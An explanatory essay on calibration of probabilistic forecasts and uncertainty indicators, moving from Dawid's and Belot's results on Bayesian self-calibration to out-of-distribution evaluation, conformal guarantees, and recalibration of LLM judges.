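A forecaster with no record on unfamiliar questions might hope to find the flaws in her confidence by reflecting on it. Statisticians and philosophers have studied an idealised version of whether this can work since the early 1980s. Their usual example is a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain every evening and sees the next day whether it rained.

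The forecaster is a coherent Bayesian. Her prior is a probability distribution over all possible sequences of wet and dry days, and each evening she uses it to work out the probability of rain given everything she has seen so far. Coherence means that her probabilities are consistent with each other, so nobody can offer her a set of bets that all look fair to her but together are certain to lose her money.

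### Certain of her own calibration

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that such a forecaster must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Let $c_i$ be her forecast for day $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A checker picks out days to examine and has to decide whether to include each day before seeing its weather. If the number $n$ of chosen days grows without limit, then with probability one according to her prior,

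$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{chosen days}} (y_i - c_i) \to 0.$$

To test calibration at 0.3, the checker includes every day with a forecast close to 0.3. The forecaster is certain that the share of wet days among them will end up close to 0.3. If the checker did not have to choose the days before knowing whether it rained, it could include only dry days and make any forecaster look bad.

The proof treats the forecaster's errors like a gambler's winnings from fair bets. By her own probabilities, her expected error $y_i - c_i$ is zero every day, whatever happened before. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. The average error over $n$ days has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$, so over 10,000 days its standard deviation is at most 0.005. Dawid extends this to infinite sequences with a convergence theorem for martingales, which model a gambler's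 fortune over a series of such bets.

This depends on her prior, because the expected error is zero only if rain has the probability she gives it. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane mentions a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days.

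Dawid also considers a more sensible forecaster, who assumes that rain has the same unknown chance every day, independently of other days, and regards all values of that chance as equally likely. After $r$ wet days out of $n$, her forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose each day has the same weather as the day before 80% of the time. About half of all days are then wet, so her forecast settles near 0.5 and she is calibrated overall. But after a wet day it rains 80% of the time, and she still says 0.5. She has the data that show this, but she can't learn from them that her assumption of independence is wrong, because her prior rules out any lasting connection between one day and the next.

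### Correcting one's own forecasts

Suppose the forecaster also names a median for each day's high temperature, meaning she thinks the actual high is equally likely to be above or below it. Over 100 days, the high is above her median 80 times. By her own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more is less than one in a billion. Even so, she can't coherently doubt her next median, because she chose it with the whole record in mind.

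Dawid concludes that a forecaster who learns each outcome before the next forecast can't recalibrate coherently. If it rained on only 20% of the days for which she said 0.3, she could say 0.2 the next time she would have said 0.3. But that 0.3 would already take those days into account, so she would be giving the same event two probabilities on the same information.

The problem is harmless for a statistical system, such as Dawid's example of a medical diagnosis system tuned on a training set of patients. Its users never regarded it as infallible, so a physician can recalibrate or discard it without contradicting herself when its predictions conflict with the outcomes. Dawid thinks people should be just as tentative about their own probabilities, though he admits that this is incoherent and may not improve their forecasts. He also accepts a version of "Cromwell's rule", which forbids giving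 zero probability to anything that could realistically happen. Miscalibration clearly could happen, but a coherent forecaster must give its own miscalibration zero probability. This conflict made Dawid doubt that coherence is always the right standard.

Kadane is less worried, because to have a complete prior, a forecaster would need to anticipate every future discovery about the weather and decide beforehand how much each would influence her, which nobody can do. He also points out that no finite record determines what happens in an infinite one, and asks what finite sequence of events should persuade him that he is miscalibrated.

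### Sequences that defeat a forecaster

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent prior would produce calibrated forecasts on every sequence of weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out. For any forecaster, suppose the chance of rain depends on her forecast $x$. If $x$ is at most 0.5, the chance of rain is $x + 0.5$, and if $x$ is higher, it is $1 - x$. When she says 0.3, it rains 80% of the time, and when she says 0.7, it rains 30% of the time. No forecast equals the chance of rain it produces, so she is miscalibrated at every value she uses often.

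Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but it could still produce the same sequence of wet and dry days as this rule. Every forecaster therefore has sequences on which she fails.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

The philosopher Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, turned this mismatch between certainty and performance into an argument against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) Applied to calibration, it has four premises:

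1. A rational forecaster has a single prior and updates it on what she observes.
2. Any such forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run.
3. For every such forecaster, miscalibration is typical of the sequences she might see, and she can work this out.
4. It can be reasonable to believe that one has some chance of failing at such a task.

If all four are true, Bayesianism forbids a reasonable kind of modesty.

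The second premise is Dawid's theorem. Belot proves the third with a game in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*. Two players build an infinite sequence of daily weather by taking turns adding any finite number of days. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee that the finished sequence has it. In Belot's example, which uses forecasts of snow, the second player adds days on which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, and continues until the average error exceeds 0.25 on either the days with low forecasts or the days with high ones. The first player may then add days that bring the average error back down, but the second player can raise it above 0.25 again on the next turn, so errors this large keep recurring.

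Most of *Bayesian Orgulity* concerns the different task of judging, from a growing string of zeros and ones, whether the complete infinite string belongs to a certain class, such as the periodic strings. Suppose no finite amount of data could settle a person's mind for good. Whatever digits she has seen, more digits could make her think the string is probably periodic, then more could make her think it probably isn't, and so on forever. She is certain at the start that her opinion won't keep switching like this, but on typical strings it does.

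Belot anticipates the objection that these strings are far-fetched sceptical scenarios that a rational person may ignore. He answers that they are ordinary possible data, and that observation eventually rules out every false hypothesis about which string is the one being observed. Banning open-minded priors wouldn't help either, because the calibration version applies to every prior.

### Which premise to give up

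Adam Elga denies part of the first premise, or at least part of what it usually includes. The theorems behind the second premise assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this assumption, a lottery could have a ticket for every whole number, each with zero probability of winning, even though one of them is certain to win. Elga argues that Bayesians who don't require countable additivity can give a positive probability to failing in the long run.

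This reply allows a coherent forecaster to be modest about her calibration over an infinite future, but not over any actual record, because the variance bound above doesn't need countable additivity. By a standard inequality, she must be at least 99% sure that her average error over the next 10,000 days will be no more than 0.05. Dawid suspected that his conclusion would hold without countable additivity if suitably interpreted.

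Brian Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against forecasters with a single precise prior, but argues that it doesn't extend neatly to those who hold a set of priors. Suppose one prior in the set gives rain a fixed chance of 0.8 and another a fixed chance of 0.6. Each implies that its own forecasts will be calibrated and the other's won't, so a forecaster who holds both need not be certain that either's will be. The same is true for finite records. But this forecaster no longer has a single number to report, and the physician needs one to compare with her threshold.

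In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object to the use of typicality because a typical sequence in Belot's sense need not be a probable one. With probability one, a fair coin comes up heads half of the time in the long run, but in typical sequences the share of heads never settles, since the second player can push it above 0.9 and then below 0.1 on every turn. A rule that tied opinions to what is typical would therefore require people to hold extreme views about long-run frequencies before they see any data. They propose a different standard of modesty, under which scientists with rival opinions should let new facts settle their disputes.

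In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart reply that this misreads Belot, who doesn't endorse such strong conditions. He objects that Bayesians are *obliged* to be certain of success. This obligation also makes his argument relevant to miscalibration. A forecaster may have good reasons to trust herself, but if her certainty follows from coherence alone, she would have it with any prior, so it is no evidence that her forecasts are any good.

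### Calibration on any sequence

Oakes's construction depends on knowing the forecast before the weather is decided. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster who picks her forecasts partly at random can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes. They describe forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who wins if the forecaster can't randomise.

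Suppose the forecaster gives only two forecasts, 0.45 and 0.55, each on half of the days, and half of all days are wet.

| Forecast | Wet days if Nature knows the forecast | Wet days if she tosses a coin after Nature has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100% | about 50% |
| 0.55 | 0% | about 50% |

In the middle column, Nature puts all the wet days where the forecast is low, and each forecast is off by 0.55. When the forecaster tosses a coin, Nature can't match the weather to her forecast, and each forecast is off by only about 0.05. If Nature made every day wet, the coin alone wouldn't help, but the forecaster would see the rain and switch to higher forecasts. The coin conceals her next forecast, and she learns from the outcomes where on the scale it should be. A finer scale reduces the remaining error.

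Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated over a fixed number of days without knowing Nature's strategy. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any random choices but not how they turn out. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest value on her scale, and be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference who announces a randomised strategy first in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss. So she must also have a strategy that works when she announces first.

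Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that when Nature sees everything except the forecaster's random choices, the best guaranteed calibration error in general shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Halving this error therefore takes four times as many rounds.

### Calibrated without knowing the subject

This method uses no knowledge of the weather, so a record of good calibration can't distinguish a meteorologist from someone who knows only the past outcomes. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with weather that alternates forever between dry and wet. The table adds the Brier scores.

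| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … | 0.10 | 0.01 |

As with the constant indicator in the clinic, the first forecaster has a better ECE than the third, even though the third found the pattern that the first missed.

A more demanding test could reveal the first forecaster's error by looking separately at the days that follow a dry day, when it always rains but the forecast is still 0.5. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, showed that under a sufficiently strict criterion of this type, any two sequences of forecasts that pass must agree in the long run. But Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that limits any test ending after a fixed number of days. If the test nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing about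 the subject can pass it just as reliably, on every sequence, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way.

This problem is limited because the ignorant forecaster has to know the test or the range of possible tests, and she may also need enormous computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that she could pass only if she could factor certain large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test can identify which one by comparing them. The ignorant forecaster also needs to see outcomes as she goes along, but an indicator doesn't receive them when an evaluator tests it on held-out cases without updating it.

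### What feedback can repair

A forecaster who learns the outcomes can recover from a change that she doesn't understand and hadn't thought possible. Suppose again that at a confidence of 0.8, only 60% of the clinic's diagnoses from the new machine are right. If the physician's prior treats the two machines as identical, she can't discover the difference by reflection, but confirmed diagnoses will reveal it. Out of 25 new scans with a confidence of 0.8, she expects about 20 to be right. If only 15 are, she has good reason to lower the confidence for that machine, because a result that low would occur less than 2% of the time if the indicator were calibrated. She doesn't need to know why accuracy fell, but she must keep separate records for the two machines, since the new one supplies too few scans to change the overall accuracy much.

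### Unfamiliar cases without feedback

Dawid's theorem requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before her next forecast. He contrasts this with earlier studies in which people estimated unconnected quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, without learning the answers in between. Without this feedback, a coherent forecaster can doubt her own calibration, because she makes all the estimates herself and may be overconfident in every one.

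Suppose a forecaster has to answer 100 questions on an unfamiliar subject. She thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she gets 90% of questions on this subject right and a 1/3 chance that she gets only 60% right. Her confidence in each answer is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8. But she expects to get about 90 or about 60 right, and probably not 80. She can therefore tell that she will almost certainly be miscalibrated on these questions, but not whether her confidence is too high or too low.

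She could tell from a few outcomes, but without them her confidence has to stay at 0.8. If she learned that 9 of her first 10 answers were right, her confidence in the next one would rise to 0.89, and if only 6 were right, it would fall to 0.62.

The forecaster can't doubt her calibration unless she has considered that she might get only 60% right. Otherwise, she reports 0.9 for every answer, expects about 90 of 100 to be right, and has no warning if she gets 60. Foster and Vohra's method can't help, because the coin flip only conceals her forecast, and she needs outcomes to make any useful adjustment. She can either check the answers to some of the unfamiliar questions or assume that the unfamiliar ones resemble questions whose answers she has already seen.

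## Whether tests on unfamiliar data can be decisive

An out-of-distribution test gives an evaluator outcomes that the forecaster lacked, but only for the questions in the test. An indicator that passes a clinic's test on scans from one new machine may still fail on scans from the next. Even the first result can mislead, for example if the indicator passed only because it gave every scan low confidence.

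### Each test covers one shift

Suppose the clinic has tested its classifier on every kind of scan it could obtain. The results depend only on the true diagnoses for those kinds of scan, so they would be the same whether the classifier is right about all other scans or wrong about all of them. If it is wrong, every confident diagnosis of an untested kind of scan is a silent failure. Any confidence rule can fail this way, however well it did in the tests, unless it is never confident on untested kinds of scan. Such a rule raises a false alarm on every one of those scans if the classifier is right about them.

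Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, quantify this. Suppose a set of new cases all look the same to the indicator, and the classifier is right on either a quarter or three quarters of them, with no labels to show which. The indicator must report the same confidence $q$ in both situations, so its calibration error is either $|q - 0.25|$ or $|q - 0.75|$. The safest choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.25 in either case. Neither more labelled cases from the old source nor more unlabelled cases from the new one would help.

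The argument is valid, but like the earlier one about rival indicators, it applies to every prediction about things nobody has observed. It shows that certainty requires assumptions, but it does not make it likely that the classifier is wrong everywhere outside $T$. Each further test also rules out some of the ways the indicator could fail.

The strength of the evidence from a series of tests depends on how the evaluator picks the shifts. Suppose she draws them at random from all the shifts that users will meet, and the indicator fails on a share $p$ of these. It then passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. After eight passes, she can't rule out a failure rate of 31% at the usual 5% level. She needs 59 passes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5%. These numbers are optimistic, because real evaluators mostly use shifts that are easy to produce, such as blur.

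### When unfamiliar inputs can be recognised

The impossibility argument allows the truth outside $T$ to be anything. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined what changes if the possibilities are restricted. Their task is to classify familiar inputs and recognise unfamiliar ones after training only on familiar data. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, performs arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration.

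Without restrictions, detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable, because some inputs can occur in both the familiar and unfamiliar groups. Suppose a certain scan is equally common in both. A detector should accept it if unfamiliar cases make up 1% of all inputs and reject it if they make up 99%. The training data are the same in both situations, so no algorithm can get both right.

The problem generally remains even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, without such overlap, detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a large enough training set eventually contains every familiar input, and a flexible detector can treat everything else as unfamiliar. If the number is infinite, there are always gaps between the training cases, and the familiar data can't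 show whether inputs in those gaps are familiar. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are too many possible photographs of a cat, for example, for any training set to contain them all.

Detecting unfamiliar data is still learnable in some cases. If researchers have a fixed, finite number of familiar data sources, it is learnable exactly when a single detector can be nearly the best on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration. This condition is realistic for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different algorithms.

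These theorems concern recognising unfamiliar inputs, so they apply directly to errors only when none of the available labels fits the input. They still give evaluators a reason to specify a range of unfamiliar inputs, because a method can succeed over a specified range but not over an unlimited one.

### Low confidence everywhere

An indicator that drops to a low value on anything unusual will pass any test that counts only confident errors, as would the earlier indicator that gave every answer a confidence of 0.05. If the classifier is right on 60% of the scans from a new machine, an indicator that reports 0.6 for all of them is even perfectly calibrated on those scans, but with a review threshold of 0.8 the physician has to read every one. That may be sensible if the new machine produces 50 of every 1,000 scans, but if it produces half of them, the classifier saves her little work.

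Evaluators can expose this by also reporting AUROC on the unfamiliar data and the share of answers that users can accept on familiar data. AUROC alone isn't enough because it depends only on the order of the confidence values.

Afrin and Shihab found a practical example among "LLM judges", language models that grade other models' answers. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct, and a user accepted the answer if this was at least 0.5. Corrections fitted on other tasks improved the judges' Brier scores on average, but in this example such a correction cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. The expected loss from the decisions, which included a fixed penalty for each declined answer, rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

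### Novelty is not error

Many tests on unfamiliar data don't measure errors. Suppose a classifier that tells apes from bears is given a photograph of an ape species missing from its training data, and correctly answers "ape". A standard benchmark for OOD detection may still reward an uncertainty score for flagging the photograph. It may also reward the score for accepting a photograph of a bear from a familiar species that the classifier has mistaken for an ape.

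Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use this example to argue that researchers should test such scores on the errors of a particular classifier. Four fields had been developing confidence scores for the same stated purpose, each with its own tests and baselines. Jaeger and colleagues compared 13 scores from these fields on six image collections and two types of network. The shifts included image corruptions, new varieties of familiar classes, and images from entirely new classes. For the tests with new classes, they left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that these errors would not obscure the result.

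Their measure was AURC, the average error rate among accepted answers. The table compares the ordinary softmax score with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Both scores come from a vision transformer. The values are percentages, and lower is better.

| Training classes | Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
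| Broad ImageNet classes | Familiar | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Broad ImageNet classes | New varieties of the same classes | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | New varieties of the same classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs (new classes) | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (new classes) | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs (new classes) | 5.3 | 4.9 |

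The distance score has an advantage only on some images from new classes. Where a correct label exists, softmax lets fewer errors through. No score in the study beat the softmax baselines across the full range of shifts, and Bungert and colleagues later found consistent results on medical images. Three learned scores did poorly outside the kinds of data their inventors had proposed them for.

Earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax because of rounding. A very confident network produces many scores so close to 1 that the computer stores them as exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. Switching from the usual 32-bit numbers to 64-bit ones raised the transformer's AUROC for detecting its own errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95.

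So the objection holds against tests that measure novelty and treat the result as a measure of reliability, but not against tests that count wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs.

### Undisclosed training data

Many developers of language models don't publish their training data, so an evaluator who asks one of these models a question about tax law can't tell whether the question is new to the model or appeared in its training data along with the answer.

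What counts as unfamiliar for a probe or a temperature depends on the data used to fit it. The evaluator knows what those data are, so the transfer experiments with probes have a clear interpretation.

Token probabilities and stated confidence are harder to test on unfamiliar data because they come from the model's own training. Writing new questions only partly solves this, since a question about the French Revolution written yesterday may closely resemble thousands of older ones. Questions about events after training ended are safer, but they test only one kind of novelty. The evaluator can also change something she controls, such as the answer options. Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", which changes the task in a known way even if the subject is familiar.

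When a model's training data are unknown, good results are harder to trust than bad ones. If the model had memorised the questions, its confident right answers are weak evidence that its confidence will be reliable on other questions. But confident errors show that the indicator failed on those questions, whether or not the model had seen them before, and only the reason for the failure remains uncertain.

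### Harder questions

New questions are often harder than old ones, so confidence may be unreliable on them because they are hard, not because they are new. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is at least as large as the difference between accuracy and average confidence. If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and average confidence stays at 0.8, the calibration error is at least 0.3. If average confidence also falls to 0.5, there may be no calibration error. Hard questions therefore damage calibration only when confidence fails to fall with accuracy.

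Calibration can also collapse on questions that are no harder than before. In a second construction by Afrin and Shihab, half of the answers have a confidence of 0.25 and the other half have 0.75.

| Questions | Right at confidence 0.25 | Right at confidence 0.75 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old task | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| New task A | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| New task B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |

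All three tasks are equally hard and have the same confidence values. On task B, confidence points the wrong way.

It makes no difference to the physician whether an unflagged error came from novelty or difficulty. A researcher who claims that novelty is the cause has to separate the two, which she can do by matching questions on difficulty. Suppose the model gets half the questions right in both a hard familiar set and an unfamiliar set, but its average confidence is 0.55 on the familiar set and 0.80 on the unfamiliar one. Difficulty can't explain the additional overconfidence of 0.25, because accuracy is the same in both sets.

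### Guarantees and their assumptions

If tests can't cover every shift, one can assume something about the shift and prove what follows. The simplest assumption is that nothing changes. In *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) sort labelled cases into bins by confidence, count the right answers in each bin, and calculate an exact binomial interval for the bin's true accuracy. If 80 of 100 answers in a bin are right, the 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.87. With several bins, they widen each interval a little so that all of them are correct at once with the chosen probability. The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the classifier is, but only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. They say explicitly that their method can't handle a change in the inputs.

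Reweighting allows a change in the mix of cases. Suppose again that the classifier is right on 90% of outpatient scans and 70% of emergency scans, and that the old scans are half and half. If outpatients now make up only a quarter of patients, the clinic can count each old outpatient scan half as much as before and each old emergency scan one and a half times as much. Estimated accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.75, which is correct for the new mix, and the clinic did not need a single new diagnosis. For any loss $\ell$, such as the squared error in the Brier score,

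$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

This requires that each input's label probabilities stay the same and that every kind of new case also occurs in the old data. If a kind is missing there, $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero and the weight is undefined.

Afrin and Shihab tested the method on their LLM judges. With an artificial shift built to satisfy both conditions, estimated weights reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good a score as the exact weights gave. When they applied a correction from one real task to another, the score was 0.362 with and without weights. A simple classifier could tell the two tasks' questions apart almost perfectly by their wording, so there was practically no overlap for the weights to use. Another representation of the text might reveal some overlap, and Afrin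 and Shihab limit their conclusion to the one they used.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The standard version assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Weighted conformal prediction relaxes this assumption by applying the weights $w(x)$ when it chooses the cutoff, and it needs the same two conditions as reweighting. At the 90% level, if a new case has more than 10% of the total weight, the method returns every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is uninformative. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1, this happens when the new case's weight exceeds 11.

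Conformal guarantees apply to an average over cases. Coverage of 90% can mean 95% on nine tenths of the patients and 45% on everyone else. Multicalibration is stricter, because it requires calibration inside every group on a list:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p,\; x \in G) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ and every listed group } G.$$

In practice, methods achieve this only approximately. The earlier indicator that reported 0.9 for outpatients and 0.7 for emergency patients satisfies the condition for those two groups, so a change in their proportions did not affect its calibration. Groups may overlap, as women and people over 60 do, but each needs enough labelled cases. The guarantee does not cover unlisted groups or changes within a group.

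### Moving a correction between tasks

Afrin and Shihab also measured how often a correction fitted on one task does harm on another, using tasks including mathematics, exam questions, programming and summaries. Their main comparison covers eight judges and 448 transfers, each moving one judge's correction from an old task to a new one. The table includes Platt scaling, which is like temperature scaling but can also shift all scores up or down.

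| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature, 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labelled answers from the new task helped slightly more than all the data from seven other tasks, and did harm about half as often. The contrast was sharper for better judges. Among four newer models, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on the 16 new answers improved it by the same amount, though this is only one judge. Each task had only 40 questions, so only the averages mean much.

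The change in accuracy between the tasks did not reliably predict the harm from Platt scaling. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when the judges graded answers from a different model. Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test on the relation between accuracy and average confidence. It can prove that a correction fails on the new task, but not that it works. With 16 labels, the margin of error was so wide that the test rejected no corrections in 2,688 checks. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it rejected 13% of the corrections whose calibration error exceeded 0.1. Teams with few labels do better to use them for recalibration than for this test.

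### The same questions with different settings

A guarantee can also break when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only a model's sampling temperature and its quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Companies change both settings for practical reasons after calibration.

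The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the softmax example show how this causes trouble. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 1 led to a rule that keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. If the second answer is right, the rule keeps it at a temperature of 1 but drops it at 0.5.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models under 12 combinations of settings, with a target coverage of 90%. In the results below, the models always ran with strong quantization and a temperature of 0.5. Calibration used either the same settings or one of the other 11 combinations.

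| Questions | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia (sorting texts by topic) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

A developer who had tested only with matching settings would have reported 90% coverage on MMLU-Pro, while users might have got 64% or 51%. On DBpedia, average coverage under other settings ranged from 79.5% to 94.6% depending on the model, so some users would have got more coverage than promised.

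If the developer knows the final settings, she can simply calibrate with those. If she doesn't, she can calibrate separately for all 12 combinations and use the most cautious cutoff. This restored the target in nearly every case but made the answer sets larger, and it protects only against the combinations she included. Doula and Mühlhäuser ask researchers to report the settings as part of the experiment, as they already do for the model and the data.

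### A robot monitor that can decline

A method can be designed to give no guarantee when the data can't support one. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for robots controlled by a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The monitor is a probe on the network's activations that raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold, ideally before the robot drops or breaks something.

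The user sets a maximum rate of false alarms among successful attempts and a minimum rate of early alarms among failed ones. For each candidate threshold, the method uses attempts with known outcomes to test the hypothesis that the threshold misses at least one of these targets. It keeps only the thresholds for which it can reject this hypothesis, with a 10% risk of error overall. If no thresholds remain, the method abstains.

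In 14 simulated runs, each with some tasks held back, the method abstained in four to seven, depending on the targets. In all the other runs, it met both the false-alarm limit and the early-alarm target on new attempts at familiar tasks. On the held-back tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of the runs where it did not abstain, and the early-alarm target in 57% to 90%. A conformal method that always returns a threshold met the false-alarm limit on held-back tasks in at most 21% of runs.

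That comparison somewhat favours the new method, which abstained from the runs in which its data were weakest, while the conformal method could not abstain from any of the 14. The new method decides whether to abstain before the robot starts work, using only the familiar attempts, and does not detect that a task is new. Abstaining keeps it from giving users a guarantee that the familiar data can't support, but for new tasks Podolinsky and colleagues claim no guarantee and report only the observed rates.

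Testing on held-back tasks did reveal a weakness that didn't show on familiar ones. On familiar tasks, a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance was the best of nine, with 71% of the maximum score for early detection. When the researchers held back a whole skill, such as stacking objects, the same monitor scored 16% on that skill, the second-worst result. The new probe fell from 68% to 39%.

### One failure and many passes

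If someone claims that an indicator works on unfamiliar data without saying which data, the claim covers every possible source, and one genuine failure refutes it. A result as poor as the earlier 15 right answers out of 25 is unlikely for a calibrated indicator, but an evaluator who tries 50 sources should expect about one such result by chance. She can check for this by repeating the test with new cases from the same source. She should also look for faults in the measurement, such as the software that recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it found no number. A confirmed failure on a new scanner is no reason to stop using the indicator on the old one.

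No number of passed tests can establish that an uncertainty indicator works on all unfamiliar data. If a clinic's indicator does well on scans from three new machines, the clinic may conclude that it works on those machines, with their current patients and settings and within the sample's margin of error. To extend this conclusion to a fourth machine, the clinic needs a further reason, such as the machine having the same detector and image processing as one of the three. Without such a reason, the clinic can use the indicator on the three machines and have a physician read every scan from the fourth until there are enough confirmed diagnoses to test the indicator there.
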